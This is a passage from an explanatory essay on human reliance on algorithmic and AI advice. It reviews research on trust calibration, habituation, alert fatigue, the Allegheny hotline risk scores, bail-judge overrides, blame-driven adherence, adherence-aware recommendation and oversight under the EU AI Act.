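- *Trust above 8, without new information:* participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This reduced over-reliance.
- *Trust below 5, without new information:* a message claimed for ten seconds that the AI was thinking. This did not fix under-reliance or improve accuracy.

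The researchers tested explanations and counter-explanations on both doctors and lay people, but tested the two kinds of delay only on lay people. We therefore don't know whether a forced pause would help doctors, who might just find it irritating. The thinking message probably failed because waiting ten seconds gave sceptical participants no new reason to believe the answer.

The timing of the explanations seems to have mattered. Doctors who saw supporting explanations for every case were less accurate than those who saw none. People who already trust an adviser don't need more encouragement to follow its advice, and these explanations gave them a plausible argument for each wrong answer.

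Srinivasan and Thomason's headline result is a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, which they measure by adding the share of right advice that people refused to the share of wrong advice that they followed. The two shares have different denominators, so their sum can exceed 100% and isn't the share of bad decisions. The 38% is the best result from several tasks and applies only to moments of low trust. It probably doesn't describe doctors, because the largest gains from supporting explanations came from lay people advised by the overconfident AI.

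The comparison at moments of low trust isn't entirely fair either. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but an explanation on one problem can change someone's trust on the next, so the people whose trust is still low later may differ between groups. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds whenever they saw a supporting explanation, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra time.

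A version of the experiment with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, produced similar results among lay people. Acceptance of wrong answers at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and rejection of right answers at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. These are useful improvements, but people who trusted the model still accepted many of its wrong answers.

Using this method at work would require knowing how much someone trusts the software. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. A hospital could ask doctors to rate their trust after every case, but they would soon tire of it.

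### What one session leaves out

In most of these trials, doctors were using the AI for the first time and used it for only an hour or two. A doctor who uses it every day for a year may come to accept its answers without reading them, start ignoring it, or learn where it tends to go wrong. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

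They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that doctors make the following share of right decisions a year after a hospital introduces an AI:

| Doctors' past use of the AI | AI available today | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 70% |
| Never | Yes, for the first time | 80% |
| All year | Yes | 74% |
| All year | No, because it has just been withdrawn | 66% |

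- The *immediate effect* is 80 − 70 = 10 points.
- The *habituation effect* is 74 − 80 = −6 points.
- The *global effect*, of having the AI all year compared with never having it, is 74 − 70 = 4 points. It is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The *skilling effect* is 66 − 70 = −4 points. These doctors have become worse at working alone.

A single-session trial would measure the 10 points, but the hospital would get 4 and would also have a new problem whenever the system went down. Doctors could just as well do badly at first and improve as they learned the AI's weaknesses.

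Randomly turning the AI on and off for each patient doesn't solve this, even over a long period. A doctor's habits from the assisted cases carry over to the unassisted ones, and a doctor who has the AI only half the time may never get as used to it as one who always has it. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose giving doctors different schedules. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. With five periods, there are ten schedules, so the experiment needs at least ten doctors, and in practice many more for a precise estimate.

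A negative habituation effect could still mean either that doctors have begun to accept all the advice or that they have grown tired of it and stopped looking at it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The hospital could get a more direct answer by occasionally giving doctors practice cases with wrong advice, since doctors who accept everything would follow it and doctors who ignore the AI would not. These would have to be practice cases because planting errors in the advice for real patients would be unethical.

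The error rates in existing trials also limit what they can show about regular use. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, a 23-point fall in accuracy on those cases would lower average accuracy by just over one point. But doctors who see 19 good recommendations for every bad one may check less carefully, so each error could mislead more of them. The mammogram experiment imitated this on a small scale by starting with ten correct suggestions.

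Mistakes can put people off an algorithm, as in the experiments on algorithm aversion, but only if people discover them. The participants in *Adjust for Trust* learned the right answer within seconds, but doctors at work often don't. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI and never hears that it was wrong may grow more confident in the AI after each mistake.

Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that the algorithm does not change during a trial. But developers often replace language models, and a doctor who has learned where one version fails may have to start again with the next. These replacements make long trials harder to interpret and might keep doctors permanently in the early stage that short trials measure.

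### How these tasks differ from setting markdowns

Pricing mistakes are usually small and numerous. A manager who accepts a poor price for one category of skirts loses some revenue, but good decisions on other categories can make up for it, so Zara could reasonably judge its software by total revenue. A hospital also has to consider which cases its software gets wrong and how serious they are, because success with other patients does not help a patient whose cancer was missed.

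Some medical errors are easier to recognise than pricing errors, though. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms, and a biopsy may later confirm it or rule it out. A Zara manager sees her sales within a week, much sooner than many doctors learn what happened to a patient, but she never sees what another price would have earned. She may therefore learn less from her results than a doctor does. Including obviously bad prices in her recommendations would test whether she was paying attention, but not whether she could improve on a price that was only slightly wrong.

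Zara's software also displays a price and a revenue forecast without giving reasons for them. Language models can produce an argument for almost any answer, which gives people something to check but can also persuade them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), lay people faced moral dilemmas after hearing answers from what they believed was an AI. The paper reports that answers with one or two sentences of reasoning swayed people more than bare answers did. But that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of how it measured conformity, so the experiment with CORA is better evidence that persuasive support can make wrong advice harder to resist.

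If a retailer added written explanations to its recommended prices, managers might therefore follow both good and bad prices more often. The retailer could test this first by adding a chatbot's explanations to a simulated clearance sale like the one proposed earlier. If the explanations made managers accept wrong prices much more often, the retailer would do better to leave them out, or to show them only to managers who were refusing good advice.

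## Records of advice systems in hospitals, courts and child protection

Unlike short trials, the records of clinics, courts and child-protection agencies cover what professionals do with advice over years of ordinary work. But researchers must determine afterwards which advice was wrong, and often they can't.

### Reminders that doctors click away

Medical-record software interrupts doctors with alerts, for example that two drugs interact or that a patient is due for a vaccine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them.

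Ancker and colleagues studied 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of primary-care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software issued about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

"Workload" could mean three different things here, and only two of them went with lower acceptance of reminders:

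| Meaning of workload | Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Patient load | 100 more visits a year | +1% (not significant) |
| Alert volume | One more reminder per visit | −30% |
| Repetition | 5 percentage points more repeats | −10% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 30% takes a clinician from accepting 20% of reminders to accepting 14%.

Patient load was measured in visits per year, which reflects how much a clinician worked at these clinics. A doctor who works there two days a week may be rushed on both days, and the records contain no data on time pressure or interruptions. The result for patient load therefore doesn't show that busy clinicians respond like unhurried ones, and it doesn't contradict the joke experiment, in which customers arrived faster than participants could serve them.

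The effect of alert volume is large enough that an extra reminder may not increase the number a doctor accepts. The median clinician in the study got 3.2 reminders per visit. Suppose a doctor gets three per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers her acceptance rate to 14%, the number she accepts falls to 0.56 per visit.

The reason may be lack of time rather than fatigue. A doctor might have time to act on only 0.6 reminders per visit, however many she sees. Her acceptance rate would then fall from 20% with three reminders to 15% with four, a drop of 25%, which is well within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). If so, removing reminders would raise the acceptance rate, but doctors would not act on any more of them. Removing the least important ones would still help.

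The effect of repetition is harder to interpret. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Reminders presumably recur mostly because nobody acted on them the first time, so clinicians who override a lot would see more repeats even if repetition had no effect on them. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode its repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it.

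Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians accept an alert less often as they get used to it. Of six new reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak in acceptance and then a fall. It was a flu-vaccine reminder, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and in an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

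Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors 0.2%, a large relative difference that remained after adjusting for how ill their patients were. The nurse practitioners may have been more careful, or the doctors may have known more about which drug interactions matter, but nobody checked which overrides were right.

Newer studies find that alerts often add to the work they are meant to help with. Of the 48 studies of alerts in a 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, and some staff switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British hospital study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than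 nurses who received fewer than 10. Some of that evidence is self-reported.

Timing seems to matter too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The New York reminders also usually appeared as a chart was opened.

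People in the joke experiment used advice more when they had more work, but clinicians in these clinics used it less when they received more of it. Both results make sense if people are trying to save work. Accepting advice saved work in the joke experiment, whereas accepting a reminder in the clinics means ordering a test or giving a vaccine, and dismissing it takes one click.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

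In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the staff who answer its child-protection hotline and decide which calls the county should investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and comes from county records on the family, such as earlier contact with child welfare or the courts. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory". Staff could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

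For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software missed parts of some families' histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what they had done up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low.

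Planting such errors in real cases of suspected child abuse would be unethical, but the accident allowed much the same test. Suppose two families should both score 19, and the fault gives one of them a 12 although nothing about the family has changed. If staff blindly trust the score, they will investigate this family as rarely as any other family with a 12. If they look at the family's history for themselves, they will investigate it about as often as the family that scored 19.

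Staff behavior was much closer to the second description. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was lower than it should have been and about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed.

This agreed with the county's later decisions as well as with what the software would have calculated. After an investigation, the county decides whether to provide services to the family. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, it provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

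There is weaker evidence that staff corrected scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they noticed some of the errors. At lower scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, from *commission errors*, in which they act on a mistaken flag. Staff seem to have avoided many omission errors. We can't tell from the 57% how many commission errors they made, because they might have investigated many of the same families without a label. Before the software was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families who would have received the label.

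Staff appear to have used the scores and corrected some of the bad ones. After the software arrived, they investigated 71% of the families who deserved the label, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. The supervisor rule probably accounts for some of the increase.

This fault was unusually easy to correct because staff could see the original records, including the history that the software had missed, and had learned to judge calls before there was a score. A mistake in the records themselves could have misled both the staff and the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that new employees who have always had a score might look at the records less.

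People made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentences that Maryland's guidelines recommended to judges. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that these mistakes affected the sentences judges gave, although judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

### Bail judges who override the software

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

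The judges had one legal aim, to release most defendants while keeping *misconduct* (missed court dates and new arrests) low. This makes their decisions easier to assess than a doctor's or a hotline worker's, but two difficulties remain.

A judge who overrides the software may do so only because she is more lenient. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare the outcome with that of releasing the 80 whom the software ranks as least risky.

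She will also have detained some of those 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Comparing judges can help estimate this, because the court assigns them more or less at random. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Extending the line to 100% suggests that 14% would commit misconduct if judges released all the low-scoring defendants.

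Angelova and colleagues estimate by this method that the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the software would have done at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better, and that nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

Misconduct among released defendants was about 16%, but the estimate for releasing everybody is 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures strangely imply that the 17% they detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 8%, half that of the people they released.

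Some direct evidence supports the surprising finding that judges are that bad at choosing whom to detain. Judges who released more people did not see more misconduct among them, as they would have if stricter judges were detaining the riskiest defendants. The exact size of the effect is less certain. If the 14.7% is one point too low, which is within its margin of error, the 8% becomes 14%. Other ways of extending the line gave similar results, but the estimate depends heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the outcomes of released defendants are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the software.

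The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so their rate of adherence wouldn't have identified them. They seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to demand money for release, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

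The weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a salient case, in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. Misconduct did not detectably fall.

Most judges had too few cases for a reliable individual estimate, so a court that wanted to let the best 10% override freely and restrict the others would struggle to tell them apart. Teaching all judges which information predicts misconduct may be more practical, though nobody has tested whether that works.

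### Who takes the blame for a release

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it adds no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) could separate the effect of recommendations from that of risk information because Kentucky introduced them at different times. Court officers could already tell judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

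Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in 32% of cases, whereas the law recommended it for about 90%. In roughly 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, lenient bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants.

Part of that increase came from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already been considering it by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The change in judges' decisions at that cutoff implied that they had used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20%, she estimates that recommendations increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

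Another check was limited to people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors in the formula. Judges should have little need for software to identify these people as low-risk, but lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, people may blame her. If she detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody will ever know. In simplified form, her model says that a judge demands money if:

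chance of misconduct × blame for a bad release > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge loses 10 points if he misbehaves. Her expected loss from releasing him without payment is 2 points. If she demands money, there is a 50% chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, in which case she loses 3 points. That expected loss is only 1.5 points, so she demands money. Now suppose the state recommends lenient bail, so she can say she followed the recommendation if he misbehaves. If this reduces the blame to 6 points, her expected loss from releasing him without payment falls to 1.2 points, and she does so even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

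The effect of the recommendation is well supported, but this explanation for it is less so. Judges who rejected the recommendation had to give a reason, so accepting it was slightly easier, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges could also see from the recommendation what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied because they thought they should.

Evidence from elections makes the blame explanation more plausible. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when the judges had most to lose from a bad release. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so there was no sign that following the recommendations more often had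 improved the judges' decisions.

### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the recommendation as the reference point, whereas at Zara it was last year's result. In the model, the decision-maker chooses between a safe option, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. A mistake hurts her more if she made it against the recommendation. The extra harm could come from an audit, public criticism or regret.

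Without the extra cost, she should release a defendant if his risk is no higher than:

cost of a needless detention ÷ (cost of a needless detention + cost of a bad release)

If a judge counts a needless detention as a loss of 1 point and a bad release as a loss of 3, she should release any defendant whose risk is 25% or less. If the software recommends detention, and a bad release against this advice would mean a further personal loss of 2 points for her, her limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. Both limits apply to her estimate of the risk after she has considered the recommendation, so the fall from 25% to 17% reflects no new information about the defendant.

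A recommendation can then be worse than none. Suppose the software recommends detaining 100 people, and the judge can tell from what she already knows that 50 of them have a 20% risk and 50 have a 40% risk. The cost to society is:

| | Best decision | Decision under the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people with a 20% risk | release: 50 × 0.2 × 3 = 30 | detain: 50 × 0.8 × 1 = 40 |
| 50 people with a 40% risk | detain: 50 × 0.6 × 1 = 30 | detain: 50 × 0.6 × 1 = 30 |
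| Total | 60 | 70 |

The judge's adherence rises from 50% to 100% while her decisions get worse. In this example the recommendation contained no information that was new to her, so she would have decided better without it. When a recommendation does contain new information, the benefit may or may not outweigh the harm.

The model is a reason for firms to be cautious about raising adherence by making overrides uncomfortable. If Zara required approval for large price changes, for example, a manager who knew about the roadworks might accept the wrong price to avoid seeking approval.

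McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software should less often give the recommendation that people are too afraid to reject, and should give none when it is unsure. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it also removes the pressure to follow one in the cases where the decision-maker's own knowledge is most useful.

Their later experiment, in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, supports the more general idea that good advice can differ from the software's own best decision. Participants made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with different kinds of recommendation. They did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it mainly when they were unsure. With its advice, they did better than people alone or any of the algorithms alone. But the participants had no voters or auditors to fear, so the experiment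 doesn't measure how much such pressure affects a judge.

### Advice that fails if people follow only part of it

Some plans work only if people carry out every step. Suppose a hospital's software recommends taking a patient off an old drug this week and starting a new one next week. With the old drug, 60% of patients recover. If the doctor follows both steps, 80% recover. If she stops the old drug but never starts the new one, only 20% do.

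Now suppose that she follows each recommendation with the same probability, and otherwise does what she would have done before the software arrived. That means continuing the old drug in the first week, or waiting to see what happens if the patient is already off it. The recovery rates are:

| Chance of following each step | Patients who recover |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 55% |
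| 75% | 64% |
| 100% | 80% |

If the doctor follows each step 50% of the time, for instance, half of the patients stay on the old drug, and 60% of them recover. The other half stop taking it. Half of those patients then get the new drug and the rest get nothing, so on average 50% of them recover. The overall recovery rate is 55%, which is worse than without the software. Even though the new drug is better, the software should recommend staying on the old one unless the doctor follows each step more than two-thirds of the time.

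Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, developed a general method for this problem, which they call *adherence-aware* recommendation. They assume that what people actually do is a mixture of the software's plan and their old habits:

actual policy = adherence × recommended policy + (1 − adherence) × old policy

The software then looks for the recommendations that make the actual policy as good as possible, instead of those that would be best if everyone followed them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the software can find its recommendations efficiently and that they never do worse than the old policy. They also prove that an ordinary plan can do arbitrarily badly when people follow only part of it.

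Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, often rejected the software's choice of box for an order. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation when workers were more than 50% likely to overrule it. Workers then rejected fewer recommendations, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

The basic method assumes that people are equally likely to follow good and bad advice, but the Allegheny hotline staff overrode the software more often when its score was wrong. If doctors follow the software mainly when it matters, its original plan may work better than the formula predicts. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the method to let adherence vary with the situation, but a hospital would need good data on when its doctors follow advice. It would also have to update the data, because doctors may change their habits once the advice changes.

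### What EU law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software for emergency patient triage but not for clearance pricing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse recommendations. A 2026 amendment postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

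Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but sets no standard for how well they do it. It doesn't apply to the American bail judges, who rejected more than half of the software's recommendations to detain, yet most of them still did worse than the software. Being aware of automation bias doesn't seem to be enough either, since trained doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors.

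The family's original records were more useful to the hotline staff, who could check the software's score against them. An overseer who sees only the score, or the software's own summary, can't do this. A hospital could comply with Article 14 more meaningfully by showing doctors the underlying test results and giving them time to read them.

A hospital could also make doctors less afraid to override the software by investigating bad outcomes in the same way whether or not the doctor followed the recommendation. If it investigates them only after an override, it creates the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Treating both cases the same would remove at least the part of the penalty that comes from investigations.
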